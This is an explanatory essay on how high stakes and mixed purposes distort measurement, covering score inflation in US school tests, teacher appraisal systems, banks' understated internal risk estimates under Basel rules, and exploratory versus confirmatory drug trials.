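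Newton asks readers to imagine that the science test for 11-year-olds shows exactly what level each pupil has reached on the day. He then describes five people who use the result.

| User | Decision | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Head of science at the next school | Which class to put a pupil in | The pupil's level at the start of the autumn term |
| Science teacher | What target to set | The level the pupil could reach by 14 |
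| Personal tutor | Whether to recommend three separate science courses | The pupil's general aptitude for science |
| Parent | Which primary school to choose | The general quality of teaching there |
| Politician | Whether education policy is working | The overall quality of education |

Even a perfect test of a pupil's level on one day doesn't directly answer any of these questions. The head of science needs only a small extra assumption, that pupils forget little over the summer. The parent has to assume that good results come from good teaching, but they may come from pupils' home backgrounds. Newton therefore argues that evaluators have to check the accuracy of results separately for each use.

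A test that measures every pupil perfectly can also be a poor measure of schools. Suppose a school tests 50 pupils each year, and pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 1. Some year groups are stronger than others by luck, so the change in the school's average from one year to the next has a standard error of

√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2.

If better teaching raises pupils' true level by 0.1, the school's average will still fall about 31% of the time. A state that punished schools whenever their average fell would punish nearly a third of those improving at this rate, even if nobody had coached a pupil or changed an answer.

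Another difficulty with the politician's use, Newton points out, is that scores should rise in the first years of any new curriculum, as teachers get used to the material and the form of the test. The rise doesn't show that the teachers have improved, or that their pupils know more than pupils who followed the old curriculum.

### Campbell's law and score inflation

So far, nobody has responded to the test. Campbell's law, Donald Campbell's warning about the corruption of indicators, concerns what happens when people do. In the second part of his 1975 statement of the law, Campbell warned that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more likely it is to distort the activity they use it to monitor.

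In one of Campbell's examples, private contractors in Texarkana taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to the children's gains on a test. They taught the answers to questions from the final test, and defended this by saying that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but lost their value once the scores became the goal.

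Score inflation occurs when test scores rise more than pupils' knowledge does. Koretz attributes it to cheating and to two kinds of legal test preparation, which he calls reallocation and coaching.

Reallocation means moving teaching time towards the topics that the test emphasises. It inflates scores when the neglected topics also matter. Suppose each topic *i* has a weight *w* on the test and a weight *v* in the subject as a whole, and pupils' performance on it changes by Δ*p*. Then

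inflation = Σ (*w*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ) × Δ*p*ᵢ.

A subject might have ten equally important topics, of which the test covers five. Teachers spend more time on those five, and performance on them rises by 10 points, while performance on the other five falls by 6. The test score rises by 10 points, but pupils' mastery of the whole subject rises by only 2 (half of 10 minus half of 6). The test correctly shows that pupils know the tested topics better, but it is a mistake to treat those topics as representative of the rest.

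New York's eighth-grade maths tests made this easy. One algebra standard, on angles formed by parallel lines, came up six times in four years, while another, on representing numerical information in several ways, never did.

Coaching teaches pupils to use incidental features of the questions. Over five years, New York asked 12 questions about applying percentages, and 11 of them took one of two forms. Most seventh-grade questions on scientific notation required pupils to identify the largest of four numbers. A teacher could tell pupils to pick the number with the largest exponent, and to compare the first parts only if two exponents tied. Pupils could then get the marks without understanding what an exponent is.

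The line between coaching and cheating isn't always clear. Koretz describes a review sheet with a question about how much each member of a band had to raise, using the rule f(b) = 12000/b. The exam had a question about how much each cheerleader had to pay, using the rule f(n) = 420/n.

Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that the effect of teaching to a test depends partly on what teachers leave out. Some educators had claimed that teaching to a good test does no harm. In Koretz's account, one school leader argued that the state test measured important skills, so pupils whose teachers taught to it would learn important things. But some of the most serious score inflation that researchers had found was in Kentucky, where officials had based the test on the state's own standards.

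Making the questions less predictable would help, but testers need some questions whose difficulty they already know to compare this year's pupils with last year's. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, notes that a test often repeats 20% or more of the previous year's questions, and that testers prefer the repeated questions to be representative of the whole test. This makes scores easier to compare, but it also makes old papers excellent material for coaching, so the test is easier to manipulate when teachers' jobs depend on the results.

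### Comparisons with a low-stakes test

Researchers measure score inflation by comparing scores on the high-stakes test with scores on another test of the same subject that teachers have no reason to prepare for. They use this "audit test" to see whether an improvement extends beyond the questions that teachers and pupils prepared for, and AI developers can use a held-out test in a similar way. The usual audit test in the United States is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which officials give to samples of pupils without reporting scores for individual pupils or schools.

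An early experiment showed that test scores can become inflated even without formal sanctions. In 1991, Koretz and three colleagues studied a district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced none of the formal sanctions introduced later. They randomly assigned groups of pupils to different tests. Four years after the district adopted a new test, its third-grade maths scores were too high by about half a school year.

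The table gives the gains that later studies found, measured in standard deviations. For comparison, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) cites a difference of about 0.25 in third-grade reading between small and large classes in Tennessee.

| Place and subject | Gain on the high-stakes test | Gain on the low-stakes test |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, fourth-grade reading, 1992–94 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
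| Texas, fourth-grade reading, 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49, depending on ethnic group | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| Chicago, maths and reading, by 2000 | Roughly 0.2 to 0.3 above the earlier trend | No improvement from the policy among younger pupils |

Koretz and Barron also compared maths scores in Kentucky. The comparison is especially fair because the state's legislature had required its test to reflect the same frameworks as NAEP. After three years, gains in the fourth and eighth grades were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that Kentucky's teachers credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

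Kentucky's pupils may have learned more later. In an analysis on the federal education statistics agency's website, Wise noted that the state's NAEP average in fourth-grade reading rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a statistically significant gain. But schools also excluded more pupils from NAEP, 8.9% compared with 3.9% in 1994. If the extra 5% would have scored 40 points below the rest, excluding them raised the average by about 2 points, or a third of the gain. The remaining gain would be a little less than twice its standard error, which is suggestive evidence of real progress.

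Klein and colleagues compared the scores of successive groups of Texas pupils on the state test and on NAEP, a national test. On NAEP, Texas improved more than the country as a whole in fourth-grade maths, but not noticeably more in fourth-grade reading or eighth-grade maths. The state test showed much larger gains in all three. It also showed the gap between white and black pupils shrinking substantially, while NAEP showed it widening slightly. Officials who relied on the state test would have thought their policy was reducing inequality.

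The same team gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after they took the state tests. The table shows how closely results on different tests agreed, first for individual pupils and then for school averages. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 no linear relationship.

| Tests compared | Pupils | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| The team's maths test and multiple-choice science test | 0.55 | 0.78 |
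| State maths test and the team's maths test | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| State maths test and state reading test | 0.81 | 0.85 |

School averages normally agree better than individual scores because averaging removes some of the error. That happened with the team's own tests, but the agreement between the state maths test and the team's maths test disappeared when scores were averaged by school. The state test gave some information about which pupils were better at maths, but almost none about which schools were. The sample was small, with twenty schools from one part of Texas, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from it. But a 95% range for the correlation of 0.02 runs only from about −0.43 to 0.46, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference from 0.78.

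In 1996, Chicago began holding back low-scoring pupils and putting low-scoring schools on probation. In a 2005 study, Brian Jacob compared the city's scores with its own earlier trend and with scores in other large Midwestern cities. Scores rose sharply on the test that counted. The policy did not improve younger pupils' results on the Illinois state test, which had lower stakes. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from skills specific to the test and from pupils trying harder. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education and spent less time on subjects that didn't count, such as science and social studies.

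These comparisons are imperfect because two tests of the same subject never cover exactly the same material, and pupils may try harder when the result matters. But greater effort can't easily explain why a gap keeps growing year after year. Koretz concludes that score inflation is common and often very large, though studies covering several states have not found it everywhere.

### How much was cheating?

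Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated how much outright cheating took place in Chicago in *Rotten Apples* (2003). They looked for classrooms where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where many pupils gave the same unlikely run of answers. They concluded that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure could be higher, because the method would miss a teacher who changed a few answers on each paper. Cheating became more common when the incentives to cheat increased.

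Phelps, a critic of the usual account, blames score inflation on lax security rather than high stakes. His main example is a scandal from the 1980s, when every American state that used a certain kind of test reported scores above the national average. Those tests had no formal stakes. This is good evidence that inflation doesn't require official sanctions, and the 1991 experiment supports that conclusion. But publicity can also put pressure on teachers.

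Better security would prevent much of the cheating but would do little about reallocation, which teachers can practise using old papers and memory. Texas wrote a new test every year and published the old one. Each year's test closely resembled the last, so teachers could reallocate without seeing the questions in advance.

### Real learning under pressure

Accountability may have improved learning even where scores were inflated. In a 2011 study of the No Child Left Behind Act, Thomas Dee and Jacob used NAEP scores so that coaching for state tests couldn't explain the results. They compared states where accountability was new with states that already had similar policies, where the act changed less. By 2007, the act had raised fourth-grade maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations in the states where accountability was new. They found some improvement in eighth-grade maths, mainly among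 disadvantaged pupils, and none in reading.

A gain of 0.23 is substantial, close to the effect of small classes in Tennessee. This estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups of states would otherwise have followed their earlier trends, which researchers can't check directly. Koretz reviewed the field two years later and thought the net effect on achievement was still unknown because the research designs and data were weak, though he saw some signs of modest and inconsistent effects. The evidence is consistent with pressure having improved some teaching, especially in maths, while high-stakes scores greatly exaggerated the improvement.

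A state that sees only the inflated scores can't tell which schools produced real gains. It may reward a school that coaches pupils well for the test and tell others to copy it. A teacher who spends time on untested material that pupils will need later can look worse than a colleague who skips it.

### Appraising teachers to coach them and to dismiss them

Teacher appraisal has a similar conflict, but the measurement depends more on people's willingness to be honest with each other. A head teacher who watches a lesson may want to help the teacher improve, or may need evidence to dismiss them. In 1988 James Popham, an American testing expert, called combining these purposes a "dysfunctional marriage" of formative and summative evaluation. He argued that teachers won't reveal their weaknesses to someone who can end their careers. The appraiser therefore learns too little to help them. Popham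 recommended that different people do the two jobs.

Campbell had gone further, suggesting that evaluators should refuse to use programme evaluation to judge individuals, partly because people who feel threatened can sabotage the evaluation.

Between 2009 and 2017, most American states rewrote their teacher appraisal systems, often both to improve teaching and to remove the weakest teachers. In *Revisiting the Widget Effect* (2017), Matthew Kraft and Allison Gilmour found that evaluators in most of the 24 states they studied still gave very few teachers the lowest rating. Kraft and Gilmour also surveyed evaluators in a large urban school district, who privately considered more than three times as many teachers to be below "proficient" as they rated that way.

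The principals' explanations partly support Popham. Some didn't want to discourage new teachers who had potential, so their role as coaches distorted their ratings. Others found it uncomfortable to tell a teacher the truth, lacked time to document a poor rating and provide the required support, or feared they couldn't find a better replacement. These other problems would remain even if principals had no coaching role.

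Neal suggests making evaluators rank schools against one another so that they can't rate all of them above average. That would limit leniency, but some school would rank last even if all of them were good.

In a 2021 study, Joshua Bleiberg and colleagues compared states that introduced the new appraisal systems at different times. They found that the systems had, on average, essentially no effect on achievement or how far pupils went in education. That average includes many systems in which, as Kraft and Gilmour showed, almost nobody received a poor rating, so it is weak evidence about what an appraisal system would do if its ratings were candid.

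Two cities had better results. In Cincinnati, trained peers and principals observed experienced teachers several times during a year and gave them detailed feedback. Eric Taylor and John Tyler found in 2012 that pupils taught by a teacher after the appraisal year scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher in maths than pupils taught by the same teacher before it. They found no such gain in reading. The appraisals could affect teachers' careers, although experienced teachers seldom faced serious consequences.

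Washington, DC attached much larger consequences to its system, IMPACT, which began in 2009. In its early years, a teacher normally had five observations, three by a school administrator and two by "master educators" from outside the school. Observers discussed the results with the teacher. The district dismissed teachers who received the lowest rating once or "minimally effective" two years in a row. Teachers with the top rating could earn bonuses of up to $25,000, and a second top rating brought a permanent pay rise.

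In a 2015 study, Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers who scored just below a cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were nearly identical, so the consequences of the rating probably caused the later differences between them. A first "minimally effective" rating made teachers about 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily. Those who stayed improved by 0.27 standard deviations of teacher performance, compared with teachers just above the cut-off. The prospect of a permanent pay rise improved the best teachers' performance by a similar amount, 0.24 standard deviations.

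Dee and Wyckoff measured improvement with IMPACT's own ratings. Campbell's law is a reason for caution here, because teachers may have learned to perform well during observations. A 2017 study by Melinda Adnot and colleagues found that when low-rated teachers left and were replaced, pupils' scores rose by about 0.21 standard deviations in maths and 0.14 in reading. This shows that the ratings contained real information about teaching. But the researchers used the district's own tests, which also counted towards some teachers' ratings. An audit test of the same classes would have been stronger evidence.

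IMPACT is a serious counterexample to the view that one system can't both improve teachers and dismiss them. But its designers had followed some of Popham's advice. The outside observers didn't have to work with the teacher the next day or find a replacement, and the district provided coaches who didn't decide ratings. A district that copied only the threat of dismissal might not get the same results.

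### High stakes and mixed purposes

High stakes can distort a test even when it has only one purpose. The American exam for accountants mainly decides who gets a licence, and its computer-based version has many features that designers later proposed for school tests. Neal reports that the pass rate on one part rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010, while its content and format stayed roughly constant. In 2011 the examiners changed the format without significantly changing the content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth in one year. Neal attributes this pattern to companies that had taught candidates how to handle the old format.

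The exam may still serve its purpose, because the best accountants probably learn test-taking tricks at least as easily as the others. Coaching is a bigger problem in schools. A state holds teachers accountable in order to improve everyday lessons, and coaching takes time away from those lessons.

Using one test for several purposes can cause errors even when no rewards or sanctions depend on the results. A tutor who reads a science score as a sign of aptitude may give bad advice even if nobody prepared for the test. A school with 50 pupils may seem to decline because one year group happens to be weaker.

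When a test has several purposes, attaching high stakes to one makes the results less reliable for the others. Kentucky and Texas wanted their tests both to put pressure on schools and to show whether pupils were learning more, but the pressure inflated the scores. If the states had used the tests only to reward schools, they would still have rewarded some coaching, but they would not have mistaken the inflated scores for a record of pupils' progress.

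Replacing tests with teachers' own assessments wouldn't solve this, as Newton told Parliament. High stakes can corrupt those assessments too, for the same reasons. He also warned critics against comparing an existing system, whose faults are known, with an untried ideal.

Neal proposes two separate tests. One would have low stakes and stay similar from year to year, so that the public could follow what pupils know. The other would determine rewards for educators, and its questions and formats would change as much as possible. Its scores wouldn't be comparable between years, but they wouldn't have to be, because the state could group pupils who started at a similar level and see which educators' pupils ranked higher at the end of the year.

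This would protect the record of pupils' learning. It would reduce coaching on the second test but not end it, since teachers would still have an incentive to look for patterns in the questions. The unfamiliar questions would also measure each pupil less reliably, although averaging over many pupils would partly offset this. The idea is plausible, but Neal presents it as a research agenda, not as a system that has already worked.

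Klein and colleagues recommend a less radical change, in which states would use one set of measures for decisions about pupils and another for decisions about schools. Outsiders would give the second set to samples of pupils. Sampling allows each pupil to answer different questions, so the test can cover much more of the subject in the same time. Koretz suggests placing unfamiliar audit questions inside the ordinary test, which would let a state measure score inflation routinely.

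Every extra test takes time from teaching, so Newton doesn't recommend a separate one for each use. He thinks a reasonable compromise might be two or three systems, each serving three or four compatible uses. For schools, it matters most that the test that determines rewards is separate from the test officials use to check whether those rewards work.

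## Bank risk models used to set capital requirements

State officials commissioned the tests used to judge schools in Kentucky and Texas. Bank supervisors, by contrast, let large banks produce the risk estimates used to set their own capital requirements.

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, who take losses before depositors and other lenders do. Regulators require a minimum amount of capital because governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue failing banks, which encourages banks to borrow more and take more risk than is good for everyone else.

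### How a bank's own estimate sets its capital

The minimum comes from agreements by the Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and supervisors. Its first agreement, Basel I (1988), gave every loan or other asset one of five fixed risk weights between 0% and 100%. Multiplying each asset by its weight and adding up the results gives a bank's risk-weighted assets. For a single loan, the rule is

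capital = 8% × risk weight × amount of the loan.

Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed €8 million of capital to lend €100 million, whether the company was safe or risky. Risky companies pay more interest, so a bank could earn more on the same capital by lending to them.

Basel II, which the committee issued in 2004 and Germany introduced in 2007, tried to fix this. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes how a bank could keep fixed weights or, if its supervisor approved, use its own risk measures as the main inputs to a formula for risk weights. The most important input was the probability of default, the chance that a borrower would default within a year. In the simpler version of this approach, the bank estimated only that probability, while in the advanced version it also estimated how much the borrower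 would owe at default and how much of that the bank would lose.

Suppose a company wants to borrow €100 million without collateral. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives figures for two possible estimates under the simpler version.

| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54% | 76% | €6.09 million |
| 0.38% | 65% | €5.19 million |

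The lower estimate saves the bank €0.9 million of capital, or about 15%. With the €6.09 million it would otherwise have needed, it could make about €117 million of such loans. Risk weights rise steeply at low probabilities of default and then flatten out, so slightly lowering the estimate for a safe-looking company saves more capital than the same reduction for a risky one.

### The use test

The committee foresaw that banks might want low estimates. Part of its answer was the "use test", a condition for adopting the internal approach. A bank's ratings and estimates must play "an essential role" in how it approves loans, manages risk and divides capital among its businesses. A rating system built only to satisfy the regulator doesn't qualify. In Germany, a bank also had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years.

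The Basel Committee's *The IRB Use Test* (2006) explains the reasoning. If a bank used its estimates only to calculate required capital, it might try to make them low and would have little reason to keep them accurate. If its managers also relied on them when lending, mistakes would cost the bank money, so the regulator could trust the estimates more. The committee hoped to keep banks honest by combining the two uses, which is the opposite of Popham's plan to keep teacher appraisal honest by separating its two uses. The Basel Committee's current guidelines, *Credit risk* (2026), repeat the argument.

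One weakness in the argument is that many lending decisions depend on which borrowers are safer, while required capital depends on how likely each one is to default. A bank that halved all its default estimates would still rank its borrowers correctly but would have too little capital. Setting an interest rate does require an accurate estimate of default risk, but under the use test a bank may use different estimates for pricing than for capital if it documents the difference and can justify it.

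The managers who use the estimates may not want them to be accurate either. Plosser and Santos (2014) point out in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* that banks allocate capital internally, so a department can gain from a low risk estimate just as the whole bank can.

### German loans with and without a stake

Behn and colleagues used German central bank records of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted the internal approach. Supervisors approved these banks' models one group of loans at a time, so for several years the banks reported default estimates both for loans whose capital requirements depended on those estimates and for loans that still had fixed weights.

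| Average for the 45 banks | Capital depended on the estimate | Capital did not yet depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The estimates that determined capital were too low in all five years. Differences between the borrowing companies could explain some of the contrast between the two groups, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. Banks whose capital depended on the estimate gave estimates 22% to 29% lower than banks whose capital did not. If the banks had used actual default rates for all the loans under the internal approach, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of those loans, an increase of 76%.

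Banks also charged more interest where their risk estimates were lower, even to the same company in the same year. This counts against the use test, because it suggests that the people setting interest rates knew about risks that the official estimates left out.

About 70% of the missing capital related to the loans that banks reported as safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimated probability of default, the average estimate was 0.06%, but 0.53% of borrowers defaulted. Chance errors could explain some of that gap, since loans whose risk was underestimated are more likely to fall into the lowest group. But chance errors should also make the estimates in the highest group too high, and those estimates were too low as well.

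Supervisors first approved the models with the best data, which should have made the estimates used to set capital requirements more accurate. The interest rates are the weakest part of the study. Behn and colleagues had to infer them from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 of about 297,000 yearly loan records. A higher rate can also reflect something other than risk, such as a borrower with few alternatives.

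### Several banks and one borrower

Plosser and Santos studied 15 very large banks that took part in syndicated loans (loans that several lenders make together) in the United States. Their data cover 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's estimate of a borrower's probability of default with the median estimate from the banks reporting on the same loan in the same quarter.

Some banks were consistently more optimistic than others, with average estimates ranging from 25% below the median to 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates, by about 0.07 points for each percentage point less capital relative to risk-weighted assets. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in estimates between banks with little capital and banks with plenty could reach 1 percentage point, enough to change risk-weighted assets by about a third.

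Plosser and Santos also found that a bank's risk estimates fell when its own capital fell. A permanent difference in culture can't explain this, even though a bolder bank might both hold less capital and judge borrowers more kindly. The link with capital was stronger for private companies, where banks have more room for judgement because outsiders know less about them.

The study's main weakness is that it has no correct answer to compare the estimates with. It measures whether a bank's estimates were lower than its peers', and the peers may have been too cautious. Typically only two of the banks reported on a loan, so the median was the midpoint between their estimates. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates didn't yet affect their required capital.

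### Trading losses

Trading provides much faster feedback than lending. Each day, a bank can compare its trading losses with its reported "value-at-risk", which is usually the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted how often losses exceeded value-at-risk at 16 commercial banks from the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. If a bank's figures are accurate, its losses should exceed them about 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days, however large its risks are.

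Banks' losses exceeded their figures an average of 0.54 times per quarter overall, but the average rose from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009. In one quarter, UBS's losses exceeded its figure 25 times. After adjusting for each bank's usual record and for market conditions in each quarter, Begley and colleagues found that a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's capital led to 1.17 more of these excess losses in the following quarter, more than twice the overall average.

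The rules penalize excess losses only weakly. Required capital for trading risk starts at three times a ten-day version of the bank's value-at-risk. The multiplier rises after five excess losses in a year, to a maximum of four after ten. A bank that reports 80% of its true risk initially needs 20% less capital. If supervisors then apply the maximum multiplier, it needs 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 times its true risk, only 7% more than if it had reported accurately. A bank that is short of capital now may accept that later increase in exchange for the initial saving.

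The financial crisis could have produced Begley and colleagues' result without any dishonesty by banks, if those with the worst models also lost the most capital. The researchers therefore compared banks just above and just below the five-loss line. Banks just above it had already faced much of the extra scrutiny, so they had less to lose from understating their risk. In the next quarter, they had almost five times as many excess losses as those just below.

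This is useful evidence, but a bank with five excess losses may also have a slightly worse model than a bank with four. The two explanations are hard to separate completely because there are only 497 quarterly observations from 16 banks, and many of the losses fell in one crisis.

### Understatement, selection or error

Honest disagreement explains some of the differences between banks' risk estimates. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks gave widely different default estimates for the same loans, but only a few were consistently high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link such differences to banks' models and private information as well as their incentives. But honest error doesn't explain why a bank's estimates fall when it is short of capital, or why the same banks were accurate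 or cautious about loans whose capital requirements didn't depend on the estimates.

The concentration of understated risk in certain loans is weaker evidence that banks are trying to save capital than it appears. Behn and colleagues found the greatest understatement among safe-looking companies and attributed it to the larger capital savings there. Plosser and Santos found that the link between a bank's low capital and its low risk estimates was stronger for risky loans. They also attributed this to the capital rules, because the estimate for a risky loan must be cut more to save the same capital. If both patterns count as evidence of the same motive, neither is a strong test of it. Plosser and Santos also measured the differences in percentage points, so a bank that cut every estimate by a fifth would show a larger difference on risky loans without targeting them.

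When a German loan moved to the internal approach, its default estimate did not change significantly, so there is little sign that staff lowered existing estimates. New loans were a bigger source of error. By 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform had understated actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before.

A bank could underestimate its borrowers' risk without meaning to. If several banks assess a company, the most optimistic one may offer the best terms and win the business, so each bank ends up with borrowers whose risk it has underestimated. But a bank that believed its own low estimates should have charged those borrowers less, and the German banks charged more.

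The best-supported explanation is selective choice. A bank can choose whichever defensible method gives the lowest figure, or leave out bad news about a borrower that nobody else can verify. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that reported trading risk varied systematically with the simulation method and how much past data a bank used, and that banks with little capital chose less conservative methods. Begley and colleagues found that the risk reported by banks with little capital also responded less to recent market volatility.

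Selective choice can be deliberate. The interest rates suggest that some people at the German banks knew the risks were higher than reported, but none of these studies can show what the modellers intended. Behn and colleagues state that they are not suggesting outright fraud.

### Mixed purposes or self-measurement?

In the German comparison, banks measured the risk of both groups of loans, but their estimates were too low only where capital depended on them. Self-measurement therefore causes the problem only when the bank also gains from a low estimate.

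A bank that made a separate estimate just for the regulator would have at least as much reason to understate its risk, so combining purposes didn't create the gain from understating it. The main fault was letting banks measure the risk that determined their own costs without a strong independent check, and the use test failed to make up for this as intended.

Outside information seems to help. The link between low capital and low estimates of risk was weaker for public companies, and Behn and colleagues found smaller effects among the few German companies with an external credit rating. In the published version of their study, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) warn about regulation that relies on self-reporting. AI laws also rely on self-reporting when they depend on developers' own evidence.

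Supervisors could have built the models themselves, but Behn and colleagues doubt that this would have solved the problem. Banks would have learned which companies' risk the official model underestimated and lent more to those companies, an example of Campbell's law. But supervisors would have had no reason to favour low risk estimates, so having them build the models would probably have removed some of the bias.

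Checking the banks' models was also difficult. Supervisors had to examine hundreds of models one at a time, and they couldn't see the interest rates that Behn and colleagues used. Defaults are also rare, so detecting errors takes a lot of data. Suppose a bank reports a default probability of 0.38% when the truth is 0.54%. Even if defaults were independent, a supervisor would need to follow about 10,000 loans for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Defaults cluster in recessions, so the supervisor would need even more data.

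### The floor and its cost

During the financial crisis, many people lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios. The Basel Committee therefore designed *Basel III* (2017) to reduce excessive differences in how banks weighted their risks.

The committee had proposed a stricter reform that would have banned the internal approach for loans to financial institutions and the largest companies, and for shareholdings, according to Central Banking's *Basel Committee restricts bank options for internal modelling*. It argued that banks can't model every kind of credit risk reliably enough to set capital, as Banking Day's *Basel Committee to limit use of IRB* reported. The milder final rules raised the minimum values for default estimates, narrowed the choice of methods and set a floor on the resulting capital requirements.

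This "output floor" requires a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would give, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms*. Internal models can therefore reduce required capital by at most 27.5%, as the Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* explains.

Suppose all of a bank's loans resembled the €100 million loan in the earlier example. On those Basel II figures, the floor would require at least €5.8 million of capital per loan (72.5% of €8 million). Estimating a default probability of 0.38% instead of 0.54% would then reduce the required capital by €0.29 million per loan instead of €0.9 million. But the floor applies to the bank's total, so a bank can still understate the risk of some loans if others keep the total high enough. The 72.5% figure was a negotiated compromise, according to *Basel III*,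 an article by Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, so it doesn't measure how wrong the models were.

The floor was due to begin in 2022 and tighten over five years, but the committee postponed it. The revised timetable in Botsford Associates' *Basel IV* puts it at 65% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2028. Countries have to write the rules into their own law, and some have taken longer. In the United States, federal agencies proposed a new package of capital rules only in March 2026, according to a law firm's summary on a Columbia Law School blog. European supervisors have also checked models more closely, and in 2017 the European Central Bank began a review with more than 200 on-site examinations.

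Cruder rules can bring back the problem that Basel II was meant to fix. Once a bank reaches the floor, replacing a risky borrower with a safe one in the same category no longer reduces its required capital, so the bank again has a reason to prefer the borrower that pays more interest. The internal models were also useful for comparing borrowers. In Germany, the models that determined capital were slightly better than the others at distinguishing companies that would default from those that wouldn't, but their estimates were too low overall, which made them unreliable for setting capital.

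The German banks that joined the internal approach also increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and by more to companies with low estimated risk, in line with the reform's aims. Behn and colleagues don't weigh this benefit against the danger of having less capital to absorb losses.

A supervisor could keep each bank's ranking of borrowers and correct only the overall level of its estimates, by pooling several years of defaults across all the bank's loans and scaling up the estimates if they had been too low. For the German loans under the internal approach, the average correction would have been a factor of about 1.5 (2.6% divided by 1.8%). Pooling would ease the shortage of defaults, but the correction would come late, and a bank could still shift its lending towards borrowers whose risk its model underestimated. The output floor is cruder, but it limits the damage immediately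 and doesn't require the supervisor to prove that a particular model is wrong.

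## Drug trials that explore and drug trials that confirm

Drug companies, like banks, produce most of the evidence their regulators rely on. But drug regulators have rules about which evidence counts for which purpose. A company may search widely for a promising dose or group of patients. To show that the drug works, it normally has to run another trial and fix the question and analysis before the first patient joins.

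Companies test drugs on people in phases.

| Phase | Usual participants | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tens of people, often healthy volunteers | What doses can people tolerate? |
| 2 | Up to a few hundred patients | Does the drug show promise, and at what dose? |
| 3 | Hundreds or thousands of patients | Does the chosen dose do more good than harm? |
| 4 | Patients using the approved drug | What rare or delayed effects appear? |

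### Learning and confirming

In 1997 the American pharmacologist Lewis Sheiner described these phases as two cycles of learning and confirming. In the first cycle, a company learns what dose people can tolerate, then confirms in a small group of patients that the drug shows some promise at that dose. In the second, it learns how benefits and harms vary with the dose and the patient, then confirms in phase 3 that its recommended treatment works.

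A confirming trial answers a yes-or-no question, while a learning trial usually answers a "how much" question, so they need different designs. A learning trial might test many dose levels in very different patients and fit a mathematical model to the results. A confirming trial tests one or two dose levels in large, randomly assigned groups and relies on as few assumptions as possible. Sheiner thought companies concentrated on the confirming trials that regulators demanded and learned too little about how to use their drugs.

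Patterson (2010) writes in *Experiences with Learning and Confirming in Drug and Biological Development* that companies have since aimed their early trials more at learning. Maloney (2017) goes further in *A New Paradigm*, arguing that the ultimate goal of most drug development should be precise estimates of how dose affects both benefit and harm. Such estimates would be more useful to a doctor choosing a dose than a verdict on a single dose. But a regulator still has to approve or reject the drug, and a company seeking approval has more room to choose convenient assumptions in a complicated model than in a simple comparison.

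The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies, makes a similar distinction. Its 1998 guideline E9, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, defines a confirmatory trial as an adequately controlled one that tests a hypothesis stated in advance. In an exploratory trial, researchers may change the design as results come in and choose a hypothesis after seeing the data. Exploratory trials can add to the evidence for a drug, but ICH doesn't accept them as formal proof that the drug works.

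Exploratory trials often recruit a narrow group of patients in whom an effect should be easiest to see, whereas ICH wants the patients in confirmatory trials to resemble future users more closely. One trial can have both exploratory and confirmatory parts if the protocol, the plan written before the trial begins, makes clear which is which.

### Choosing and confirming with the same patients

Suppose a company tests four ineffective treatments in four independent comparisons, each with a 2.5% chance of making the treatment look effective by luck. The chance that at least one looks effective is

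1 − (1 − 0.025)⁴ ≈ 9.6%.

If the company reports only the best-performing treatment and uses the usual 2.5% error rate, the real risk of a false positive is almost four times the stated one. In practice, the treatments often share one placebo group, which makes their results less independent and the risk somewhat lower.

The company can restore the stated rate by naming one treatment in advance and basing its claim on that treatment alone. It can also use the four comparisons to choose a treatment, then test it on new patients. Luck in the first trial doesn't affect the new patients' results, so an ineffective treatment again has a 2.5% chance of passing, however the company chose it. AI developers use held-out tests for the same reason.

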